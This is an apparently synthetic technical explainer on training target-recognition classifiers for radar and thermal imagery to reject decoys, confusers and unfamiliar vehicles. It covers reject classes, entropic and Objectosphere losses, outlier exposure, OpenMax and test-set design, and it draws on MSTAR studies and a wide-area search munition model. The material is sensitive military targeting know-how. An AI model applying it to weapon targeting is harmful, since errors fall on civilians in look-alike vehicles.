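# Training Target Classifiers with Decoy, Confuser and Reject Classes

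## What are decoy, confuser and reject classes, and why are they used?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and names military objects in sensor data. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar ATR, divides the job into detection, which locates possible targets in a large image, and classification, which names each one. Decoy and confuser classes are groups of non-targets that developers include in a classifier's training data. A reject class lets the classifier label an object "not a target". Without it, the classifier has to choose the closest match among its target classes, even when the object isn't a target.

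### What goes in and what comes out

The classifier usually works on small pieces of a scene. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, describes a radar setting in which one image may cover a square kilometre or more. A fast pre-screening program scans the image and cuts out "image chips" of a few hundred square metres, roughly the scale of a vehicle. Some chips contain a target and others a tree or a shed.

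Chips can come from an ordinary camera, a thermal imager (which records heat) or synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path. Radar works at night and through cloud. However, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Fein-Ashley, Ye and colleagues, 2023) explains that a SAR image has only one grey channel, and that the same vehicle can look quite different when the radar's angle or frequency changes.

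For each chip the classifier returns a list of probabilities, one per class. A neural network first computes a raw score z for every class it was trained on. A final step called softmax then turns the scores into shares of 100 percent:

probability of class i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_N))

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a real tank scores 9 for "tank", 3 for "troop carrier" and 2 for "howitzer". Softmax gives "tank" 99.7 percent. Now suppose an unfamiliar truck matches all three classes badly and scores 2, −4 and −5. The differences are the same, so "tank" again gets 99.7 percent. The truck looks very little like a tank, but it looks even less like the other two classes, and the percentage reflects only that comparison.

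Classifiers without a softmax have this problem too. Bapst, Tran and colleagues (2017) explain it geometrically in *Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models*. A simple two-class classifier learns a flat boundary that divides the space of possible inputs into two infinitely large regions. The training examples occupy a small patch of each region, but any other input still falls in one or the other. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the stronger result that, for a very common family of neural networks, confidence is almost always high far enough from the training data.

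That theorem is about inputs far from the training data, but a bulldozer is fairly close to a tank. The evidence for close cases is experimental. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports a test on bird photographs in which the unknown species resemble the known ones. A classifier built on DINOv2, a strong general-purpose image model, wrongly accepted 16 percent of the unknown birds overall and 44 percent of those on which its confidence was at least 0.9.

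A small experiment at Sandia National Laboratories shows the same thing with vehicles. Bray and Erteza (2021), in *Next-Gen SAR ATR*, trained a network to separate nine types of vehicle from natural clutter, then tested it on a tenth type, the D7 bulldozer. The network classified all 274 bulldozer images as "target". Bray and Erteza considered this a success because they counted the D7 as a target, but it would be a 100 percent error rate for a user who wanted bulldozers rejected. The network could also answer "non-target", and did so correctly for 20,320 of 20,325 clutter images. Training on trees and fields evidently did not teach it to give that answer for a bulldozer.

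The simplest way to handle unknown objects is to reject any chip whose top probability falls below a threshold. This sometimes works well, but how much it helps depends a lot on which unknowns appear. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for this method on thermal images of vehicles. AUROC is the probability that a random known vehicle scores higher than a random unknown one, where 0.5 is chance. *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) reports only 0.80 for a comparable baseline on the same collection, with different unknowns and much smaller images.

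### Decoys, confusers, clutter and unfamiliar equipment

The *Military Dictionary* defines a decoy as "an imitation in any sense of a person, object, or phenomenon" meant to deceive an enemy's sensors or judgement. An inflatable tank is the standard example, and there have been many others in the war in Ukraine. A decoy's designers make it to pass for a target, and can redesign it once it stops working.

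A confuser is a real object that happens to resemble a target. The D7, a heavy tracked metal machine, is a good example. Nobody built it to fool a radar, and nobody will modify it to defeat a better classifier. Confusers can also be military. Bapst and colleagues wanted to identify the C-130 transport in overhead photographs, and chose two patrol aircraft as confusers, the American P-3 and the Soviet-designed Il-38, because all three have four turboprop engines.

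Clutter is everything else in the scene that can trigger a detection. Wise and colleagues ran a pre-screener over 100 radar scenes without targets and got about 1,160 "target-like" chips, which they sorted into six types. The largest group, with 345 chips, showed isolated man-made objects such as small buildings. Another 310 showed isolated natural objects such as trees and rocks, and the rest came from fences, roads, tree lines, streams, car parks, grass and forest canopy. The man-made group also includes some vehicles, so whether an object counts as clutter or a confuser depends partly on how it is labelled.

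A classifier with a single reject class gives the same output for "unknown" and "not a target", which is a problem when it sees real but unfamiliar equipment. Cuellar and colleagues trained on seven types of vehicle and treated four others as unknown: a pickup, an SUV, the T-72 tank and the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun. Rejecting the T-72 counts as correct in their tests. That is the right way to score open-set recognition, which means naming the known classes and rejecting everything else, but a soldier facing a T-72 should not be told that it is "not a target".

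### What each error costs

A classifier with a reject option can wrongly report a non-target as a target (false acceptance) or a real target as "not a target" (false rejection).

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, worked out the price of both for a weapon that flies over an area, searches by itself and destroys itself when it attacks. Each false acceptance uses up the munition. Let α be the number of false attacks the weapon would make per square kilometre searched, which is the density of look-alikes multiplied by the chance of accepting each one. If one real target lies somewhere at random in an area A, the chance that the munition reaches it unspent is

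P_E = (1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA)

Mission success is P_E times the chance of recognising the target times the chance of killing it. In Jacques's example of 50 square kilometres, with 0.8 for both recognition and kill, the formula gives a success rate of about 62 percent at one false attack per 1,000 square kilometres, 50 percent at one per 100, and 13 percent at one per 10. Improving recognition from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 8 percentage points at the lowest false-attack rate but less than 2 at the highest, because the weapon is more likely to have already been used on a false target.

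A miss matters less when there are many targets, because the munition can find another one and the mission has not failed. The risk of false attacks also depends on the setting. Jacques expects far fewer in a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than in a search for a command van around a highway junction. False attacks at the junction would waste munitions, but the greater harm would be to the people in the look-alike vehicles. Jacques's model lists types of non-target separately, partly so that planners can estimate the harm to civilian vehicles.

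The same model contains an early description of the remedy. In its basic form, the software has templates only for targets, so it must classify a civilian truck as either a target or clutter. If the developers add a template for the truck, the software can classify it as a truck.

A false rejection means missing a real threat, so the launcher stays in action. Developers can always reduce false acceptances, such as attacking a bus, by raising the threshold, but the classifier then rejects more real targets. At the extreme, it rejects everything and makes no false acceptances. Cuellar and colleagues leave the threshold to the user because the right setting depends on how much risk of each error the application can tolerate.

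### Targets, known negatives and held-out types

If developers train a classifier to reject bulldozers and then test it on bulldozers, a good score is weak evidence that it will reject tractors. Radar researchers therefore divide their vehicles into three groups, which Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, call mission targets, in-library confusers and out-of-library confusers. The classifier trains on mission targets, with a separate label for each type, and on in-library confusers, which all share one label meaning "none of the above". The out-of-library confusers appear only in the test. Their experiment used ten vehicle types as mission targets and three as in-library confusers, and kept the remaining types out of training.

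The two groups of confusers are, more plainly, known negatives and held-out types. Bapst and colleagues call them "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". In their view, a classifier should reject mainly by measuring how far an input lies from its models of the targets, and known negatives should only help set the threshold or refine an imperfect model. Flynn and colleagues rely more on known negatives, using them to train the rejection itself.

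### Two datasets that recur

Most public radar experiments use MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). According to Wise and colleagues, an airborne Sandia radar collected the images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. The public release has 17,096 target chips. The usual benchmark uses ten vehicle types, including the T-72 and T-62 tanks, several armoured carriers, the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the D7 bulldozer and the ZIL-131 truck. Experimenters choose whether to treat the last two as targets or confusers. The radar imaged a single D7 and a single ZIL-131, each several hundred times from different angles.

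Modern networks correctly identify about 99 percent of MSTAR vehicles, but a network can often do so from the surrounding ground alone. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, blanked out the middle of every chip, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. It identified the right vehicle 73 percent of the time, against 10 percent for chance. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, accuracy with the vehicle removed was 63 percent, against 2.5 percent for chance. A good rejection score on either dataset could therefore be partly due to the ground in the chips.

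SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) pairs measured MSTAR images with simulated ones. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains that flying a radar is expensive, so the simulated images come from computer models of the vehicles, adjusted down to the hatches to match photographs from the original collection. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reports that the small public part has 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing, across ten types, and notes that such careful matching is unlikely to be possible in the field.

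### Rejection before deep learning

Researchers were testing confuser rejection on MSTAR well before deep networks became the dominant method. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) traces perhaps the first such test to a study of a correlation filter, a template built from many views of a vehicle and slid across the chip. A match produces a sharp peak in the output, and a chip that produces only a low peak is rejected. The targets were the T-72 and two armoured carriers. The confusers were the D7 and the 2S1, neither of which was used in training. Since the 2S1 is a working artillery piece, half of this test measured how the filter handled unfamiliar military equipment.

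David Casasent and his colleagues did much of the work that followed. *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data* (Ramamoorthy and Casasent, 2004) used a feature-space classifier, which represents each vehicle as a path through a space of measurements as the viewing angle changes, and extended the tests to eight targets with two confusers. *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data* (Patnaik and Casasent, 2005) returned to correlation filters and tuned them on a validation set of confuser and clutter images. *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data* (Patnaik and Casasent, 2007) kept all confusers and clutter out of both training and validation, which made the test harder because the filters were built without any information about the non-targets.

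Open-set methods had reached thermal images by 2015. Scherreik and Rigling (2015), in *An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images*, sorted vehicles into wheeled vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and tanks, and held one or more of these classes out of training altogether. They compared ordinary classifiers with two kinds that can refuse. One marks out a slab of the feature space and rejects whatever falls on its far side, while accepting inputs within the slab or on its near side. The other sets a probability threshold from data. (Safaei and colleagues describe their own 2022 study as the first on open-set ATR, to the best of their knowledge, which overlooks this one.)

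A classifier trained on several hundred images of one bulldozer may correctly reject it because it has learned how tanks differ from other tracked machines, or because it has memorised that bulldozer. A test on the same bulldozer can't distinguish between these two explanations. The difference shows when the classifier meets an unfamiliar object, and in war the enemy decides what that object will be. The central question is therefore whether training on decoys and confusers teaches a classifier what makes a target real, or only what the fakes in its training set looked like.

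## How is a classifier trained to answer "not a target"?

A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its output is from the output the developers want for each training image. That output is obvious for a picture of a tank, but the developers have to choose one for a decoy. They can add an extra answer for decoys, or train the network to give low confidence to all its existing answers. They can also leave decoys out of training and check afterwards whether a new image is unlike the training images.

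A classifier with three target classes (tank, troop carrier and howitzer) might give an image raw scores, or logits, of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the image shows a real tank, the loss is only about 0.07, so training on it changes the classifier little. If it shows an inflatable tank, none of the three classes is correct, so ordinary training cannot use the image.

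Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, fit ordinary training and two of the remedies into one formula:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ_n Σ_c w_c × t_nc × ln(y_nc)

N is the number of training images, y_nc is the probability that the network gives class c for image n, t_nc is the wanted value, and w_c is a weight for the class. For the three-vehicle classifier the wanted values are:

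| Method | Outputs | Wanted for a tank | Wanted for a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | none (image left out) |
| Reject class | 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Entropic open-set loss | 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

When all weights are 1, training on an image pushes each logit up or down in proportion to t − y, the desired probability minus the predicted probability.

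### A reject class

The most direct remedy is to add a fourth output for "not a target" and train the network with that label on every known negative. Suppose the inflatable tank now gets logits of 4, 1 and 0 for the vehicles and 5 for the reject class. The reject class then has a probability of about 0.72, the tank class drops to 0.26, and the loss is −ln 0.72, or 0.33. Early in training, the reject logit might be 0 instead, which would give the reject class a probability of only 0.02. The loss would then be about 4.1, so this image would change the network a lot.

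Negatives usually outnumber the images of any one target. Palechor and colleagues compensate by weighting each class c by w_c = N / (C × N_c), where N is the total number of training images, C is the number of classes including the reject class, and N_c is the number of images in class c. With 500 images of each of three vehicles and 4,500 negatives, each target image gets a weight of 3 and each negative a weight of 1/3, so all four classes have the same total weight. Without the weights, a network could be right on 75 percent of the training images by rejecting everything. The weights don't account for whether a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection.

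At run time the reject class adds only one more output. The simplest decision rule is to pick the class with the largest probability, which needs no threshold. Palechor and colleagues instead ignore the reject probability and put a threshold on the largest target probability. The two rules can disagree. If the decoy's reject logit were 3.9, the tank class would get a probability of 0.51 and the reject class 0.46. The first rule would report a tank, while the second, with a threshold of 0.6, would reject the decoy. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* that the reject probability can be left out because the probabilities sum to 1, so a large reject probability already forces the target probabilities down.

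*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) describes an early character reader whose "none of the above" output had a fixed score, so characters that scored weakly for every class got low probabilities. A modern classifier with a reject class instead learns from negative examples how to score each image for that class. This works only if the negatives represent everything the classifier will have to reject, and Dhamija and colleagues doubt that they do outside standard test collections.

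They also point to a problem with the network's features, the list of numbers that the last hidden layer produces for each image and from which the network computes the class scores. A single reject class requires all non-targets to end up in one region of feature space, even though a shed and an inflatable tank have little in common. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits as the known classes and letters as negatives, then showed it characters from the Devanagari script. Most fell in the reject region, but many landed among the digits, and the network gave some of these a high probability of being a digit.

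### One reject class or one for each decoy type

Developers could avoid the single region by giving each decoy type its own output, such as "inflatable tank" or "wooden tank". Flynn and colleagues pool their known confusers under one label, while Jacques's model treats civilian trucks as a separate class with their own template.

Separate classes show the operator which type of decoy the classifier has predicted, and they let class weights protect rare types. In a pooled class, a decoy with 4,000 images will dominate one with 50, so the network can do well on the class overall while getting the rare decoy wrong. However, separate classes require more labelling, and the network has to learn to tell decoys apart when the user may only care that they are decoys.

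If a classifier has several decoy classes, the software has to add up their probabilities before it compares them with the targets. Suppose an image gets a logit of 4 for "tank", 3.7 for each of two decoy types, and 1 and 0 for the other two vehicles. The tank then gets a probability of 0.39 and each decoy type gets 0.29. Taking the largest single output gives "tank", although the total probability that the object is a decoy is 0.58.

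Neither arrangement includes an output for a decoy that nobody has photographed yet. The network might place it near a familiar decoy or nearer to the real tank. Cuellar and colleagues mention an intermediate design called MOS, which sorts the classes into related groups and gives each group its own "others" answer. A military version could have "other tracked vehicle" and "other wheeled vehicle", so the network would at least not have to group a bulldozer with a bus.

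### Training the network to be unsure

Dhamija and colleagues proposed doing without the extra output. Their entropic open-set loss is

- −ln(y_c) for an image of target class c
- −(1/K) × (ln y_1 + ln y_2 + ... + ln y_K) for a negative, where K is the number of target classes

The second line is smallest when all K probabilities are equal. With three vehicle classes, that minimum is ln 3, or about 1.10. For the inflatable tank, with probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, the loss is about 2.40. Training pushes the tank logit down with a strength of 0.60 and the other two up with strengths of 0.29 and 0.32. In effect, the network learns to give the decoy equal probabilities for every vehicle, so that no target class stands above the others.

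The classifier then needs a threshold at run time, because some target class always gets the highest probability, even when the input is not a target. The threshold has to be above 1/K, the probability each class gets when the network divides probability equally among K target classes. With ten vehicle types, 1/K is 0.10.

This loss still needs known negatives, but they don't have to resemble one another, because any features that keep the target scores balanced satisfy it. Dhamija and colleagues got mixed results when they compared it with a reject class. With the threshold set to accept 1 percent of unseen Devanagari characters, the entropic network correctly identified 96 percent of digits, compared with 75 percent for the reject class. On small colour photographs, with house numbers as the unseen type, the reject class did better, with 48 percent compared with 43 percent. Bisgin and colleagues,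 using much larger photographs, found that entropic training improved almost every rejection method they applied afterwards.

Both Palechor and colleagues and Bisgin and colleagues set all weights to 1 for this loss and leave tuning them to later work. With 4,500 decoys and 1,500 real vehicles, equal weights mean that most of the training pushes the classifier towards low confidence.

### Shrinking the features of decoys

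Dhamija and colleagues noticed that even an ordinary network tends to produce shorter feature vectors for unfamiliar images. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In their digit network, the average length was 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari characters.

If the final layer has no bias terms (constants added to each score), every logit is a weighted sum of the features, so shortening the feature vector shrinks the logits and evens out the probabilities. Halving the features in the example changes the logits from 4, 1 and 0 to 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. At zero length, all three probabilities are one third.

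The Objectosphere loss exaggerates this tendency. It adds a second term to the entropic loss:

- λ × max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)² for a target
- λ × ‖F‖² for a negative

‖F‖ is the feature length, ξ is the minimum length wanted for targets, and λ is the term's weight. Suppose the example image has a feature length of 30, ξ is 50 and λ is 0.001. If the image shows a real tank, the term adds 0.001 × 20², or 0.40, to the loss of 0.07, and training increases the feature length. If it shows a decoy, the term adds 0.001 × 30², or 0.90, to the loss of 2.40, and training decreases the feature length.

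Dhamija and colleagues proved that, without bias terms, the Objectosphere loss for a negative reaches its minimum only when the feature vector has zero length. The entropic loss alone can also reach its minimum with long features that happen to favour no class, and a small change in such an image could make the classifier favour one of the targets. In practice, the entropic loss alone already makes the features of unfamiliar images much shorter. Feature lengths averaged 50 for digits and 1.5 for Devanagari characters with the entropic loss, and 77 and 2.2 with the Objectosphere loss.

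The software can apply its threshold to the top probability, the feature length, or their product. Using the product helped in the photograph experiment but not in the digit experiment, where the network had only two features per image.

The extra term makes training harder because developers must choose both ξ and λ. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training with half of the negative classes and testing on the other half. This takes more work, but it tunes the network for non-targets that weren't in its training data, which better matches actual use.

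Flynn and colleagues applied this loss to radar, using 128 features and setting ξ to 50. Their software rejects an image when its feature length falls below a threshold δ, whatever the class probabilities are. The proof doesn't strictly apply to their network because its final layer has bias terms. At zero length the logits equal the biases, which may favour one vehicle. This is less serious because the software rejects images based on length alone.

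They chose the δ that maximises the share of confusers rejected minus the share of real targets rejected. That treats accepting a confuser and rejecting a real target as equally serious errors, which Jacques's calculations suggest will seldom be right for a weapon. They also read δ from the same curve they used to report performance, and describe no separate data for choosing it. A user in the field has no such curve for confusers that haven't appeared yet.

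Flynn and colleagues also averaged the feature lengths from 25 separately trained networks. With 250 real radar images in the training set, this raised the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.95, but it requires running all 25 networks on every chip.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, arrived at almost the same loss in the same year. For a classifier it is

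loss = average over targets of [−ln y_c] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/K) × Σ_i ln y_i]

The second average is the entropic loss for negatives. Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images, so the decoy in the example would contribute 1.20 instead of 2.40. They chose λ on a separate set of outliers, keeping it small enough that accuracy on the known classes barely fell. Because the formula averages targets and outliers separately, adding more outliers doesn't increase their total weight in the loss.

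The larger difference is where the negatives come from. Hendrycks and colleagues took a trained classifier of small photographs and trained it for ten more passes with images from a collection of 80 million pictures scraped from the web, instead of collecting look-alikes for each task. They used only about 1 percent of the collection, and 50,000 images worked nearly as well. The outliers don't need labels, but someone has to check that they contain no targets, so Hendrycks and colleagues removed the images that also appeared in their target data. A military developer using unlabelled aerial pictures would have to remove any that show real tanks, or the training would make the classifier less confident at recognizing them.

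The outlier collection also has to be varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to ordinary images, the network memorised the noise and got no better at detecting new objects. With real photographs, increasing the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30 raised their detection score from 78.5 to 85.1 percent, but increasing it to 50 added only 0.2 points.

It is harder to say how similar the outliers should be to the targets. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on outliers could help a classifier reject unfamiliar images very different from those outliers. For example, a classifier of house numbers got better at rejecting emojis after exposure to ordinary photographs. But Dhamija and colleagues found that using letters as negatives taught a digit classifier to reject photographs, while using photographs didn't teach it to reject letters. Bray and Erteza's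 network similarly accepted the bulldozer after training on trees and fields. Decoys are designed to resemble targets, so the training set needs hard negatives, which are non-targets that the classifier easily mistakes for targets.

Hard negatives alone aren't enough. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, the network improved on the hardest cases but became slightly worse at rejecting plain noise. They also warn that a network may separate targets from outliers using an easy cue left by how the two sets were prepared. In a decoy collection, that cue could be the field where the decoys stood.

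*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that outlier exposure struggles when anomalies are very subtle, and that random natural photographs help little in finding faults in manufactured goods. A good decoy differs only slightly from a real target, much as a slightly faulty product differs from a sound one, so a large collection of web images is unlikely to replace pictures of actual decoys.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a reject class with outlier exposure, which improved it but left it less competitive than an ordinary classifier trained to be unsure. Together with the mixed results of Dhamija and colleagues, this gives the "unsure" approach a modest advantage on everyday images, but it doesn't settle the choice for radar or thermal images of vehicles.

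### Thresholds and OpenMax

A developer with no decoy pictures can still reject some non-targets by putting a threshold on an ordinary classifier's top logit. A threshold on the top probability wouldn't separate the real tank from the unfamiliar truck in the earlier softmax example, because both got the same percentage. Their top logits were 9 and 2, so a logit threshold of 5 would accept the tank and reject the truck. It would also accept a decoy that scored 9.

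The threshold can be set using only images of targets. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common practice of setting it at the lowest confidence that the classifier gives to any image of a known class. This guards against rejecting real targets, but one poor image of a tank can lower the threshold for every image. It also doesn't show how many decoys will pass.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) proposed a more elaborate check called OpenMax, which uses the whole pattern of logits. A picture of a hammerhead shark, for example, usually also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales. An unfamiliar object may get a high score for "hammerhead" without raising those other scores.

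After ordinary training, OpenMax averages the logits of each class's correctly classified images. It measures each image's distance from that average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances (the top 20 in Bendale and Boult's experiments). The curve gives W, the probability that a new image is too far from the average to belong to the class.

For a new image, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and reduces the scores of the top α classes. The class with rank i keeps the fraction

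ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) × W_i

of its score v_i, and the amounts removed add up to a score for "unknown":

v_unknown = Σ_i v_i × (1 − ω_i)

Softmax then runs over all the classes plus "unknown". (The formula for ω_i follows the paper's text. The printed algorithm uses a term that shrinks with distance, which would penalise the best matches.)

Suppose the inflatable tank has logits of 4 for tank, 1 for troop carrier and 0 for the third class. It lies far from all three class averages, so W is 0.9 for each, and α is 3. The tank score falls from 4 to 1.6, and the troop carrier score falls from 1 to 0.7. The amounts removed, 2.4 and 0.3, add up to an "unknown" score of 2.7. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 0.65 and tank 0.22, so the software rejects the image. For a real tank with the same logits but close to its class average, W would be near 0 and the probability of tank would be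 about 0.92.

Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to miss unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones, because their score patterns lie too close to the known class's average. A convincing decoy is such a variant. Their classifier also had 1,000 class scores to compare, while one built for ten vehicle types has only ten and so has less information for recognizing an unknown.

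OpenMax needs no negatives to train the network, but it needs some for calibration. Bendale and Boult chose the number of distances, α and a final probability threshold by searching over training images and a sample of unknown ones. In a test on 80,000 images, OpenMax got 3,450 more right than softmax with its best threshold.

Oveis, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images*, adapted OpenMax to MSTAR without prior knowledge of the unknown vehicles. Others have added generated negative examples, as *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) does for drone radio signals. Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, found that two kinds of binary classifier identified unknown images better than OpenMax did in satellite pictures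 of ships.

### A second opinion from another model

Another way to do without negatives is to check the classifier's answer with a second model. *C2AE* (2019) uses an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The auto-encoder rebuilds the image once for each known class. With three vehicles, it would rebuild the inflatable tank as a tank, as a troop carrier and as a howitzer. If even the best attempt leaves an error above a threshold, the software rejects the image. The threshold comes from an extreme-value curve fitted to the tail of the errors. The method assumes that a network trained to rebuild tanks will rebuild a decoy badly, which is least likely when the decoy is realistic.

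Cuellar and colleagues add a second network, the detector, as a check on a classifier for mid-wave infrared (thermal) images. They leave the main classifier unchanged and train the detector on the same images of known vehicles, but by regression. The detector is trained to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, with squared error as the loss. Neither network is trained on non-targets.

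The software then compares the detector's output s_i for each class with its usual value on validation images of that class:

s'_i = (s_i − μ_i) / σ_i

where μ_i is the mean and σ_i the standard deviation. Suppose the detector usually outputs 0.9 for real tanks, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and outputs 0.6 for the inflatable one. Its standardised score is −3, meaning that the image is very untypical of a tank. The software multiplies each standardised score by the classifier's probability for that class and rejects the image if the largest product is below a threshold T, which the user sets.

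The printed rule penalises the classifier for being confident about about half of all real tanks. These tanks are slightly below average and so have a negative score, which becomes more negative when multiplied by a higher probability. The implementation presumably avoids this problem, given the results, but the formulas don't show how.

On images of only 32 by 32 pixels, Cuellar and colleagues' method detected unknown vehicles with an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.80 for the best rival method. When they replaced both networks with a larger type, accuracy on the known vehicles rose from 82.9 to 83.8 percent, but the AUROC fell to 0.82.

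Two further tests divided the vehicles by how they move. With tracked vehicles as the known classes and wheeled ones as unknown, the AUROC was 0.79. With the roles reversed, it was 0.87, but accuracy on the known vehicles was only 70 percent, compared with 80 percent for one of the rival methods. None of the unknowns in these tests was a decoy. A pickup differs from a T-72 in shape and engine, whereas a heated dummy tank copies the outline and some of the warmth of a real one.

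Zhao and colleagues check the original network's prediction against the average prediction of seven or nine copies, each with random noise added to its weights. In their data, predictions shifted more for known classes than for unknown ones, so the method treats a small shift as a sign that an input is unknown. When the shifts for the two groups overlap, this isn't enough. The method then trains a further classifier to separate the inputs already marked as unknown from the known training data, and repeats the step with another classifier.

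These extra steps need a batch of incoming data and time to train on it, which an analyst working through an archive has but a munition in flight doesn't. The threshold also depends partly on negatives, because Zhao and colleagues tuned it on a validation set that included a fifth of the samples from each unknown class. The same unknown classes then appeared in the test. They tested the method on three datasets, SCADA, GAS and ELECTRA, none of which contains images.

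### Adding rejection to an existing detector

Many detectors find and classify objects in one pass. They already have a kind of reject class, because they learn to ignore background. A low score can therefore mean either that no object is present or that one is present but the detector doesn't recognise it.

Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025) address this in detectors that drones use to spot other aircraft. They argue that applying a threshold to a single uncertainty score often confuses unfamiliar objects with background clutter. They add a processing step after the detector that separates known objects, unknown objects and background without changing the detector's own performance. On a battlefield, the same separation would let software report an unidentified vehicle but not a tree.

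Adding rejection later is convenient because nobody has to retrain a working system or collect decoys first. But Bisgin and colleagues point out that if training has left known and unknown objects overlapping in feature space, later processing of those features can't separate them. This limit applies to OpenMax and to any threshold on a finished network. A network trained only to distinguish tanks from troop carriers and howitzers may discard the seams of an inflatable hull, because they don't help it separate those classes. If it does, a later check on its features can't recover them, and the developers have to retrain the network with decoys or use a second model that takes the original image as input.

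## How can a test tell discrimination from memory?

Any of these methods can produce a classifier that rejects the decoys its developers photographed, whether it has learned to tell decoys from targets or has only memorised those decoys. To find out which, testers have to measure rejection both on new images of the negative types used in training and on images of types held out of training. Suppose a classifier trained on an inflatable decoy tank rejects 98 percent of new pictures of it, but only 55 percent of pictures of a wooden decoy tank it has never seen. It has mostly learned to recognise the inflatable. If it also rejected 95 percent of the wooden tank pictures, memory would be a poor explanation.

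Bisgin and colleagues built their tests this way from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The tests use new images of the negative classes seen in training, and images of unknown classes that appear only in the test. Their easiest test shows why the two scores aren't directly comparable. The known classes are breeds of dog, the negatives are other four-legged animals, and the unknowns include vehicles and food. Networks trained on dogs alone rejected the unknowns better than the negatives, since food looks less like a dog than another animal does. A network that has only memorised its negative classes can therefore still score well if the unknown classes are easy to reject.

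One solution is to train an identical classifier without negatives and compare how much adding them improves the results on each group. Another is to rotate which types are left out of training. In a radar experiment on missing training data, Shaya divided 40 vehicle types into four groups of ten and trained four times, leaving out a different group each time. With decoys, the same rotation would give every type a score as a known negative and a score as a held-out type.

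### How test sets mislead

A drone circling a decoy takes hundreds of nearly identical frames. If developers split these frames at random, almost every test frame closely resembles one in the training set. Shaya therefore avoids making new random splits, although the official main split of ATRNet-STAR is random. Deleting exact copies isn't enough, because models also memorise near-identical images, according to *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025).

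Training and test sets can share many images, though the overlap sometimes has little effect on scores. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) reports that 93 percent of the official test images in one overhead-imagery benchmark were also in its training set. *MMATR-X* (2026) found images from a radar dataset of aircraft duplicated in two larger collections, but removing the 160 affected images from one test set lowered the detection score by only 0.1 points.

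The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 time-series datasets, found that the test set wasn't independent of the training set in 41 of them. Under its rule, a test of recognising a class in new subjects must keep all of a subject's recordings in the same set, while a test of re-identifying a known subject needs new recordings of that subject. One dataset failed the re-identification rule because each of its five people had only one recording session. Likewise, new images of a known decoy should come from another day or another flight, not from the next frame.

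Holding out types doesn't help if the classifier can reject a new decoy by recognising the field where all the decoys stood. The simplest precaution is to photograph decoys and real vehicles in the same places. Shaya also recommends reporting the classifier's accuracy with the vehicle blanked out and with only the vehicle visible.

A classifier can also use the radar's viewing angle as a cue to the target's class. In Shaya's experiment, 30 types had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, while the other ten had them only at 15. In tests at 60 degrees, the network correctly identified 9 percent of the images of those ten types and assigned almost 90 percent to the other 30 types. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22 percent. The network seems to have learned to associate the steeper angle with the 30 types. If developers have steep-angle images of real tanks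 but not of decoys, their classifier could likewise learn to associate a steep angle with tanks.

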